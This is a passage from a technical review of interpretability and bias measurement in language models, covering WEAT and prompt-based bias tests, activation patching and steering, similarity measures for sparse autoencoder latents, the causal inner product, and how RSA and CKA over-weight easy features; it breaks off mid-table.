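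The vectors also reflect facts about the world. Across 50 occupations, the association between an occupation's name and female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its US workers who were women. We can't determine from cosines alone whether *nurse* is close to *woman* because of prejudice or because most nurses are women.

Grammar can affect the cosines too. In Spanish, the words for science, geometry, sculpture and novel are all feminine, and nouns of the same gender have closer vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore had to rewrite the Spanish version of the test, which others had translated literally from English. More generally, Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, according to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024).

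These problems matter less to researchers who want to learn about people or texts. For example, Bhatia and Walasek (2023) used word vectors to predict people's implicit attitudes toward thousands of common concepts.

### Sentences and contextual layers

WEAT requires one fixed vector per word, which a transformer's layers don't provide. May and colleagues (2019) extended the test to whole sentences. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes a version for contextual models by Kurita and colleagues (2019), which puts the target and attribute words into sentence templates. The result then depends on the template as well as the words.

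Some of these successors do not measure distances. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, point out that the measure by Kurita and colleagues uses the probabilities a model gives to words, although later researchers counted it as intrinsic. These probabilities are already part of a model's behavior. Lum and colleagues also review studies that compared intrinsic with extrinsic measures, including one of 19 language models, and report that most found intrinsic measures of little use for judging applications.

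### Biased vectors and biased applications

To compare the two kinds of bias, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made many sets of vectors with different amounts of bias. They trained the vectors with word2vec or fastText and changed the bias in two ways. Before training, they removed some of the sentences that fit a stereotype, such as one about a woman who is a talented housekeeper, or some of those that contradict it. After training, they moved the vectors, for example by bringing *she* closer to *housekeeper* or farther from it. They measured each set with WEAT, trained an application on it while keeping the vectors fixed, and measured the application's bias.

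One application was *coreference resolution*, working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", *he* is the physician. A biased program makes more mistakes when the pronoun is *she*. The other application was detecting hate speech on Twitter, in English and Spanish, where a biased program may be better at detecting hate speech against some targets than others.

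WEAT did not correlate consistently with the applications' bias across conditions. For coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec, but absent with fastText. For English hate speech, the correlation with the gap in recall (the share of hate speech that the program finds) was positive when the researchers had changed the bias by moving the vectors, but negative when they had done so by removing sentences. For gender bias in Spanish, the correlation was not positive in any condition.

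The training method could reverse an application's bias. With unmodified fastText vectors, the program's precision (the share of flagged tweets that really are hate speech) was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for those aimed at women. With word2vec vectors, it was 4 points lower for tweets aimed at men.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics*, objected that the two measures had mostly targeted different biases. The WEAT word lists covered careers and family, math and arts, and science and arts, while the coreference sentences were about jobs such as physician and secretary. Vectors can link men with math without linking them with medicine. Katô and Miyao therefore took the words for WEAT from the applications' own test data. For coreference, these were the stereotypically male and female jobs and the pronouns *he*, *him*,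 *she* and *her*. They generated 45 sets of vectors and got these rank correlations between WEAT and the applications' bias:

| Application and bias | Original word lists | Matched words |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

So the earlier conclusion holds for hate speech but not for coreference, where the mismatch had hidden a strong relationship. Katô and Miyao suggest that the coreference test mostly depends on which job the program links to a pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures. Whether a tweet is hate speech depends on much more than whether it contains a hateful word.

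The high correlations are also less useful in practice than they look. Katô and Miyao matched both the words they used to change the vectors and the words they used to measure them, so their sets of vectors differed mainly in how closely jobs and pronouns were linked. The result shows that changing these links changes the application's bias, but not that WEAT could pick the fairer of two sets of vectors from different sources. The coreference program was also still biased when WEAT was 0, with an accuracy score (F1, which combines precision and recall) about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences.

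### Biased answers from models that pass bias tests

Outsiders can't see the activations of closed models, so researchers have turned the Implicit Association Test into a prompt. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024, final version 2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues gave models a shuffled list of words. In the test for gender and careers, half of the words are about careers and half about family, and the model must write one of two names, such as *Ben* or *Julia*, next to each. The score is the share of career words paired with Ben plus the share of family words paired with Julia, minus 1, so random pairing gives about 0. If a model gives Ben six of seven career words and Julia five of seven family words, the score is $0.86+0.71-1=0.57$.

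Bai and colleagues found significant bias on this test for 15 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, across the models they tried. GPT-4 showed bias on this test but not on three standard benchmarks.

This test resembles WEAT but uses only the model's answers, not vectors. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs compared to humans*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) nevertheless treat such answers as a stand-in for a model's internal representations, and build their own measure from free associations. The weak match between answers and layers in the 5,000-noun experiment suggests that answers are a poor stand-in. Abramski and colleagues make a better argument when they cite Bai and colleagues' finding that answers predict biased decisions better than embeddings do.

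The same model can also give much less biased answers if it reasons first. Apsel and Jones ran the test 50 times for each of the 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning, on models from 2024 and 2025. These are the average scores:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

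The OpenAI row compares two different models, so their training could explain the difference in scores. The Claude comparison avoids this problem because Apsel and Jones used one model and only switched reasoning on or off. The score fell by more than two-thirds even though the model's token vectors were the same in both conditions, so no test of those vectors could have predicted both scores.

Reasoning didn't weaken every kind of association. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words that have no social meaning but tend to appear near positive or negative words, such as *restore* (peace, health) and *cause* (damage, illness). Models paired them with pleasant and unpleasant words as expected, and reasoning made no significant difference. This suggests that GPT and Claude apply what they learned about stereotypes in safety training when they reason, although Apsel and Jones didn't examine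 the reasoning.

A lower score on such a test may still be weak evidence of less bias in ordinary use. Lum and colleagues gave seven instruction-tuned models three short tests of gender bias about occupations, then had them write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English. Picking the least biased model by the short tests was no better than picking at random for finding the least biased model on the writing tasks. Results on the three writing tasks also largely disagreed, so even a realistic test may only be informative about its own task.

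### Changing activations to change the bias

The studies so far measure either vectors or behavior. To find out whether a model uses an association, researchers have to change its activations.

| Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Women's names are closer to family words | The association is present in the geometry |
| The model pairs *Julia* with family words | The association shows in the output |
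| The pairing changes when researchers edit the activations | The model uses what they edited, at least in this task |

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, studied stereotypes about the words *black* and *white*. They first compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. When asked directly whether *black* goes with negative words, guilt or weapons, the original model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the aligned one 8.1% (an unbiased model would score near 0%). When told to pair the words, the original model chose the stereotypical pairing 64.1% of the time and the aligned one 91.4% (an unbiased model would score near 50%).

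These numbers may overstate how much alignment strengthened the association. A base model is worse at following instructions, which would push its pairings towards 50%. Sun and colleagues also had the models always give their most probable answer, so a slight preference could produce the same pairing nearly every time.

When names such as *DeShawn* and *Jake* replaced *black* and *white*, the aligned model chose the stereotypical pairing only 38.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model avoids bias when it recognizes that a question is about race, but treats *black* and *white* as colors in the pairing task. To check this in the smaller Llama 3 8B, they used *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They asked the model whether a masked word refers to race or color, and replaced the mask's activation with that of *black* or *white*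 from a pairing prompt. This raised the probability of "color" relative to "race" by 0.19 in the aligned model and made almost no difference in the original model (−0.02). Activations from names moved the aligned model towards "race" by 0.35.

They then took the activations of *black* and *white* from the phrase "Race: black and white" and put them into the pairing prompts. Stereotypical pairings in the aligned 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The change worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18 of 32. Training the model on 431 examples that treat the ambiguous words as racial terms lowered the figure further, to 42.4%. (The paper's introduction credits this drop of 54.9 points to the injected activations, but it came from the training.)

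The injection is fairly good evidence that early activations for these words affect the pairings. A control, such as injecting activations from a phrase about paint, would make the evidence stronger, because replacing activations with anything unusual might make the answers more random. One of the training examples mentions disparities and corporate bias, so the model may have learned to watch for discrimination as well as what the words mean. Sun and colleagues suggest that recognizing race triggers the model's safety training, but they didn't measure this step. The 8B model is also a doubtful stand-in for the 70B one because it showed explicit bias, giving biased answers to 61.1% of the direct questions.

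*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tests how models choose which job applicants to interview, a more consequential task than comparing word pairs. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12% between races or genders. This happened in both open models and commercial ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

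The researchers then used a simple artificial data set to find directions in the activations that correlate with race and gender. While a model was judging applicants, they set its activations to a neutral value along these directions. For example, two applicants' activations at 3 and −1 along the gender direction might both be set to 1. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. The models performed about as well as before, so general damage is unlikely to explain the drop. This is good evidence that the models had been using information along these directions to make decisions. Outsiders can't make the same edit to a commercial model because it requires access to the activations.

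Sun and colleagues reduced bias by adding information about race, while the hiring study did so by removing it. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. An applicant's race shouldn't affect the hiring decision, so a model that can't use it treats applicants more equally. In the pairing task, the model has to pair *black* and *white* with something, and it seems to avoid the stereotype only if it represents the words as possibly referring to people.

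## Similar direction, similar activation, similar effect: comparing two sparse features

A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions in a model's activations, one for each latent. Researchers often need to know whether two latents represent the same feature, for example when they have trained two autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points, or when they want to follow a feature from one layer to the next. The easiest method is to take the cosine between the two directions, which requires only the autoencoders' weights. But latents with similar directions can be active on different texts, and removing them can affect the model's output in different ways.

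### Three similarities between two latents

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a similarity for each of these aspects. Latent $j$ has a direction $d_j$ of length 1 and an activation level $h_j(x)$ on input $x$. *Direction similarity* is the cosine between $d_j$ and $d_k$. *Activation similarity*, or co-activation, is

$$\rho_{jk}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}},$$

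where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. It is 0 if the latents are never active together and 1 if their levels are always proportional. Suppose one latent has levels of 2 and 1 on two texts, the other has levels of 1 and 2, and both are inactive on all other texts. Their co-activation is $(2\cdot1+1\cdot2)/(\sqrt5\cdot\sqrt5)=0.8$. Unlike the Jaccard index in the bird experiment, which compared two words by the latents they share, this compares two latents by the inputs they share, and it takes levels into account.

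*Causal similarity* compares the effects of removing each latent. Let $G(a)$ be the output, such as the scores of all possible next tokens, that the rest of the network computes from the activation $a$. Removing latent $j$ changes the output by

$$e_j(x)=G\big(a(x)-h_j(x)d_j\big)-G\big(a(x)\big),$$

and the causal similarity is

$$s_{jk}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j\cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert e_k\rVert^2}}.$$

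All three measures are cosines and therefore symmetric, but the match between two latents can be lopsided. Suvorikova and colleagues compared whole autoencoders for TinyStories-1M, a very small language model. They divided each latent's energy (its average squared activation level) among the latents of the other autoencoder, giving more to those with high co-activation. One pair of latents had *mom*, *dad* and *my* among their top tokens. About 99% of the first latent's energy went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's energy, so the second latent also covered something else.

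Co-activation can also reflect the length of the activation vector. An ordinary encoder computes a latent's level from a dot product, so a longer vector raises the level of every latent that points roughly the same way. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, trained a standard autoencoder on Qwen3-8B and another that scores latents mostly by cosine. Some of the standard autoencoder's latents had no counterpart in the other, and these were 22 times as active on the longest quarter of activations as on the shortest. Two such latents could have high co-activation without responding to the same content. The model makes little use of length, because it normalizes the activation before each attention and MLP layer. Swapping the directions of two tokens' activations changed the output 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

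### The same direction on different inputs

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that direction similarity and co-activation can differ completely, even when an autoencoder reconstructs every activation perfectly. Suppose all activations point in one direction and differ only in length, and two latents share that direction. One latent is active only for lengths up to 2, and the other only for greater lengths. Together they reconstruct every activation, but their direction similarity is 1 and their co-activation is 0.

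For the opposite case, suppose every activation is a multiple of $g_1+g_2$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. One latent has direction $g_1$, the other has direction $g_2$, and they have the same level as each other on every input. Together they also reconstruct every activation, but their direction similarity is 0 and their co-activation is 1.

The proof allows any rule for when a latent is active, which makes the first pair somewhat artificial. An encoder that gives each latent one weighted sum and a minimum threshold cannot switch a latent off as the activation grows longer in the latent's own direction. Less extreme cases occur in *feature splitting*, where one autoencoder has several latents and another has only one. If a latent for dogs splits into one for English texts and one for French texts, with equal energy and the same direction, the two new latents have a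 co-activation of 0 with each other and $\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71$ with the original.

Feature absorption can produce the reverse, a high co-activation with a lower cosine. Suppose one autoencoder has separate latents for tools and for garden tools, with directions at right angles, and both activate equally whenever the text mentions a garden tool. On those texts, a second autoencoder uses a single latent in place of both. This latent is always active together with the first autoencoder's garden-tool latent, so their co-activation is 1, but its direction lies halfway between the two original directions and has a cosine of only 0.71 with each.

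### Multiplying co-activation by a transformed cosine

To see how direction and co-activation together determine causal similarity, suppose that the rest of the network acts like a fixed matrix $J$. Removing latent $j$ then changes the output by $-h_j(x)\,Jd_j$. Only the level depends on the input, so it separates from the direction in each average:

$$\mathbb{E}[e_j\cdot e_k]=\mathbb{E}[h_jh_k]\,(Jd_j\cdot Jd_k),\qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]\,\lVert Jd_j\rVert^2.$$

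Putting these into the formula for causal similarity gives

$$s_{jk}=\rho_{jk}\,\cos(Jd_j,Jd_k).$$

Causal similarity is thus co-activation times the cosine between $d_j$ and $d_k$ after the rest of the network has transformed them. The formula does not include their original cosine.

| Two latents | Original cosine | Co-activation | Transformed cosine | Causal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, never active together | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
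| Orthogonal directions, same downstream effect | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Nearly parallel directions, opposite effects | 0.98 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |

For the second row, let the directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the rest of the network add the two numbers. It then maps both directions to 1, so their transformed cosine is 1. With the levels from the earlier example, removing one latent changes the output by −2 and −1 on the two texts, and removing the other changes it by −1 and −2. The cosine between these lists of changes is $4/5=0.8$, which matches the formula.

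For the third row, suppose the directions are proportional to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the first number has no effect on the rest of the network. Then only the second number affects the output, and it has opposite signs in the two directions. Something similar could happen in a real model if many latents' directions share a component that has no effect on later layers, just as a shared component inflates raw cosines between words.

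The two latents in the first row are interchangeable for steering, because adding the same amount of either direction to an activation would change the output in exactly the same way. Their causal similarity is 0 only because removing a latent has no effect on inputs where it is inactive. The transformed cosine is therefore the better measure for steering, while causal similarity as defined here measures whether removing either latent has a similar effect on the same inputs.

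### Where the linear approximation fails

If $J$ is fixed, causal similarity cannot exceed co-activation, so researchers could rule out most pairs without removing any latents. In a real network, $J$ changes with the input, so causal similarity can exceed co-activation. Suppose one latent has activations of 1, 3 and 0 on three texts and the other has activations of 1, 0 and 3, so their co-activation is 0.1. If the output is ten times as sensitive to both latents on the first text as on the other two, and both shift it in the same direction on the first text, their causal similarity is $100/109=0.92$.

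The approximation also fails when removing a latent moves the activation far enough that the network's response is no longer close to linear. Suvorikova and colleagues give the example $G(z)=z+Kz^3$, starting at $z=0$. The slope at $z=0$ is 1, so the approximation predicts that removing a latent with level 1 lowers the output by 1. With $K=-2$, the output instead rises by 1. The curvature at $z=0$ is zero, so measuring it there wouldn't reveal the problem. Their upper bound on the error therefore uses the largest curvature anywhere along the path, and the bound grows with the latents' levels.

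The formula is exact where the remaining computation is linear, as it is between the final normalized vector and the token scores. The paper's experiments compare autoencoders by co-activation, so they don't test how accurate the formula is in the middle layers, where researchers usually attach autoencoders.

### Strong effects at low cosines

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested whether direction similarity can reveal which latents activate which others. They trained autoencoders at three places in Pythia-160M: the residual stream after layer 7, the output of the small network in layer 8, and the residual stream after layer 8. They looked for triples in which a *state* latent from the first place and an *update* latent from the second together predict a *target* latent from the third better than their separate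 effects would.

They then removed the update latent's contribution on tokens where both it and the state latent were active. They counted the transition as strong if the removal changed the target's average level by at least twice the target's standard deviation.

| Update–target cosine | Triples | Strong transitions | Share strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or higher | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% |
| 0.5 or higher | 5,855 | 3,876 | 66.2% |
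| Any | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% |

In 88.0% of the 38,125 strong transitions, the state latent and the update latent both had a cosine below 0.7 with the target. In 62.1%, both cosines were below 0.4. A high update–target cosine is a good sign of a strong transition, but a search limited to update–target cosines of at least 0.7 would find only 6% of strong transitions.

The result for Gemma-3-4B is weaker. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of its 231,198 triples and found 12,139 strong transitions. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of these and below 0.4 in 18.9%. The 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosines included 68.2% of the strong transitions, so direction predicted strong transitions much better than in Pythia. Because they tested only some of the triples, we can't tell how many strong transitions a search by cosine would miss in the whole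 model.

These percentages don't measure how often direction similarity and causal similarity disagree. The experiment tested whether one latent activates another, not whether removing either one has the same effect on the output. The search also favored triples in which the update depends on the state, so it may have missed simple cases in which an update latent activates its target in any context.

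Some of the mismatch probably comes from the autoencoders. In Pythia, removing the update latent subtracts its contribution from the residual stream, and the target's autoencoder then encodes the result without any other part of the model running in between. The effect depends on the encoder weights that detect the target, which can differ from the target's direction. These autoencoders also keep only a fixed number of the most active latents, so removing one contribution can change which latents they keep.

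The threshold may also be easy to reach for rare latents. A target with a level of 5 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on all others has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a change of 0.1 would count as strong. The paper doesn't state whether inactive tokens count towards the standard deviation, but a smaller experiment suggests they do. When Droste and colleagues removed state latents, the median change in update latents was 40.6 standard deviations. That experiment does involve the model's own computation, because the small network reads the state and produces the update. Among the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9% showed a strong effect.

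### Matching latents from separate training runs

Direction similarity looks more useful when the latents come from the same layer. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, trained several autoencoders on layer 8 of Pythia-160M from different random starting points. They paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one so that the average absolute cosine was as high as possible:

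$$\text{MCC}=\frac1n\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\lvert\cos(d_i,d'_j)\rvert.$$

Here $M$ is a way of pairing the latents and $n$ is the number of pairs. The score was about 0.80 for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents active. In a space of 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others would have a cosine of only about 0.15, so chance can't explain the score. The 0.80 is somewhat favorable, though, because the researchers chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

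A program also described each latent in words, and a language model rated how similar the descriptions of paired latents were on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Cosine between paired latents | Number of pairs | Average similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

Each average comes from 20 pairs. The last range contains 83% of all pairs, so the table can't show whether latents with a cosine of 0.6 are as alike as those with 0.95.

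This result is compatible with that of Droste and colleagues. Programs of this type usually describe a latent from the texts on which it is most active, so the table mainly links direction to activation and gives little information about effects. Comparing separate autoencoders also makes direction and activation more likely to agree. Two latents with the same direction in one autoencoder would be redundant unless they were active on different inputs, but this doesn't apply to latents in different autoencoders. A high cosine between latents from two runs on the same layer is therefore fairly good evidence that they respond to the same thing, though a low cosine between latents from different places in a model is poor evidence that they are unrelated.

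Frequent latents were much more consistent between runs than rare ones. The average cosine was 0.51 for latents active on fewer than about 2 tokens in a million and 0.96 for the most frequent ones. Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar pattern with co-activation in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and a larger TinyStories model. The low-energy latents with 10% of the energy accounted for 28% to 40% of the difference between training runs, while the high-energy latents with half of the energy accounted for only 16% to 29%.

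Two training runs can disagree without either being wrong. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 known features. Matching the known features to their best latents gave a score of 0.95, but the score between two runs was only 0.77. When there are more latents than features, several latents can fit one feature about equally well, and different runs can learn different ones.

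Even consistent latents may not control concepts independently. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) steered Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with latents for known concepts. Steering changed the intended concept but also significantly affected others.

### Choosing a geometry for concepts

We could also look for a geometry in which the angles between directions already reflect their effects, so that we don't have to measure each pair. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes one for the end of the network, where the dot product of the final vector $\lambda$ with a token's unembedding vector $\gamma$ gives that token's score. As in the rescaling example with users and films, we can change both sets of vectors together in a way that alters the cosines but keeps every score the same. Which cosines are meaningful therefore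 depends on which of these changes we treat as harmless. For this reason, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions, is a family of hypotheses.

Park and colleagues define the geometry by requiring independent concepts to be orthogonal. A concept is a contrast between two values, such as male and female, and its direction is the average difference between words that differ only in that respect, such as *queen* minus *king*. Two concepts are *causally separable* if they can vary independently. Gender and English versus French are separable, because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. English versus French and English versus Russian are not, because a word can't be in French and Russian at once.

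A *causal inner product* is a replacement for the dot product that gives 0 for every pair of separable concepts. Park and colleagues use

$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C=\gamma^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma',$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary consists of *king* (0, 0), *queen* (1, 1), *roi* (2, 0) and *reine* (3, 1). The direction for gender is (1, 1) and the direction for language is (2, 0), so their ordinary cosine is 0.71. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

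$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the inverse by (1, 1) gives (0, 4). The dot product of (0, 4) and (2, 0) is 0, so the two concepts are orthogonal in the new geometry.

This works because the example meets the main assumption that the value of a randomly chosen vocabulary token on one concept doesn't predict its value on a separable one. If we remove *reine*, every remaining French word is male, and the cosine in the new geometry rises to 0.5. Such gaps are common in real vocabularies. For example, LLaMA-2, the model used in the experiments, splits *princess* into two tokens, so the word has no unembedding vector of its own.

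The proof also assumes that a causal inner product exists and that there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions (4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B). These assumptions still leave one positive number per dimension undetermined. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for this choice.

The causal inner product can also be described by its effects. To strengthen concept $W$ in the output, Park and colleagues add $\lambda_W=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma_W$ to the final vector, where $\gamma_W$ is the concept's direction. This changes the scores of all tokens. We can subtract the average change, which doesn't affect the probabilities, and compare the changes for $W$ with those for another concept $Z$. The dot product of the two lists of changes is the number of tokens times

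$$\lambda_W^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,\lambda_Z=\gamma_W^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma_Z=\langle\gamma_W,\gamma_Z\rangle_C.$$

Two concepts are therefore orthogonal in this geometry exactly when the changes in token scores from adding each one are uncorrelated. The cosine in this geometry is the transformed cosine from the factorization, with the centered output matrix as $J$. It gives every token equal weight, so a rare word piece counts as much as *the*.

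### Tests and criticism of the causal inner product

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, including verb forms, plurals, gender and pairs of languages. All except the relation between a thing and its parts had a recognizable direction, and most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. Adding the direction from male to female changed the most likely word after "Long live the" from *king* to *queen*. In a test with several such contexts, adding this direction barely changed the relative probability of *king* and *King*. Since the researchers edited the final vector, such changes follow from the dot products alone, so these experiments don't show that the concepts are separate in earlier layers.

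Near-orthogonality is also easy to get. *Whitening* multiplies all vectors by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}$ so that they vary equally in every direction, and the ordinary dot product of whitened vectors equals the causal inner product. In an experiment on images of digits, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* reports variances between 0.015 and 36.6 before whitening and about 1 afterwards. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening makes almost everything orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces. The cosine between two random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions typically differs from 0 by about $1/\sqrt{2048}\approx 0.02$.

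The critics reran the code from a follow-up paper that applies the same geometry to categories and their subcategories, such as animals and mammals. Categories of random objects were about as orthogonal as real ones, and so were the animal categories when the critics replaced the unembedding vectors with random ones. This is strong evidence that orthogonality alone reveals little about what a model has learned. Their other main example is less convincing. They expected *joy* and *sadness* to point in opposite directions and found them orthogonal, but the same context can make both words more likely, since either could follow "She was overcome with".

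A nonzero cosine between two concept directions is more informative, though it sometimes follows from how researchers define the concepts. For example, English–French and English–German contrasts both contain English words. If they used the same English words, and all the whitened word vectors were orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the contrasts would still be 0.5. Such shared words may partly explain the clusters that Park and colleagues found among verb forms and among languages.

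*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) focuses on these departures because whitening can produce orthogonality by itself. It examines the directions between all 28 pairs of eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most directions with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages. In Qwen3-4B, for example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French texts from Spanish ones, although neither French nor Spanish was used to compute it. This is better evidence of learned structure than orthogonality is, but similar spelling could explain part of the effect. Adding the language directions shifted the token scores as expected but gave only limited control over the language of the generated text.

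None of this work gives a geometry for the middle layers. Park and colleagues leave them to future research, as does *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), which develops a different geometry for the same final step. The covariance of the unembedding vectors can't replace $J$ for a latent in layer 8 of a deep model, because many later layers transform the latent's direction differently for each input. To compare the effects of two such latents, researchers still have to change each one and measure how the output changes.

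## Networks that compute the same thing with different representations

Two networks can give the same answer to every input and still have very different activations. This can mislead RSA and CKA, which compare two networks through their tables of similarities. Researchers can test how badly by using small networks, where they can choose what a network computes and then check whether the scores reflect it.

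### One easy feature and one hard feature

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small four-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output reported the value of a single input, $A$. The other reported whether the sum of four other inputs was odd:

$$f_{\text{easy}}=A,\qquad f_{\text{hard}}=(W+X+Y+Z)\bmod 2.$$

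The other 27 inputs were noise. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much more slowly, but by the end it got both right on every new example.

Each output is computed from a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, but the easy feature is much more prominent in them than the hard one. In linear regressions that predicted the activations from a feature's value, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on what such results mean for neuroscience. A plot of the two directions with the most variance shows one cluster for each value of the easy feature and hardly any trace of the hard one.

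The network uses the directions that carry the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the average activations with and without the feature, then added multiples of it to the activations or subtracted them. This flipped the network's answers about the hard feature without changing its answers about the easy one, unless the shift was extremely large. Flipping the answers about the easy feature took a much larger shift.

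RSA and CKA give most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose a hidden layer contains only the two features, each coded as −1 or 1, and the easy one has ten times the variance. For inputs $i$ and $j$, the dot product of the activations is $10a_ia_j+h_ih_j$, where $a$ is the easy feature and $h$ the hard one. In a network that computes only the easy feature it is $a_ia_j$, and in one that computes only the hard feature it is $h_ih_j$. If the features are independent, the CKA scores of the two-feature network are

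$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{101}}=0.995\quad\text{(easy only)},\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{101}}=0.10\quad\text{(hard only)}.$$

The two-feature network does everything that either of the others does, but it looks almost identical to one and almost unrelated to the other.

Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared trained networks with RSA. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to those trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look particularly similar to each other. The researchers also trained networks on several easy tasks or several hard ones. Networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. Grouping these networks by RSA score would therefore put networks with different tasks together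 and separate networks with the same task.

The variance a feature explains doesn't depend only on its difficulty, and easier features don't always explain more. A feature present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. In transformers, features that came earlier in the output generally explained more. Color, the easiest feature to learn, explained the most variance in some image networks, but in ResNets it was shape, the hardest. In small networks trained with Adam, the hard feature even explained slightly more than the easy one when the researchers randomly switched off a moderate share of the units during training. So the variance a feature explains is a poor guide to its importance, and we can't correct for this just by assuming that hard features are always underrepresented.

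### Learning order and alternative encodings

Easy features explain more of the variance in a network's representations than hard ones, partly because the network normally learns them first and features learned early tend to explain more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap shrank, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

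The rest arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. A simple example is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is 1. One network might have a unit for "X or Y" and a unit for "X and Y", and subtract the second from the first. Another might have units for "only X" and "only Y", and add them.

| X, Y | Either | Both | Only X | Only Y | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
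| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

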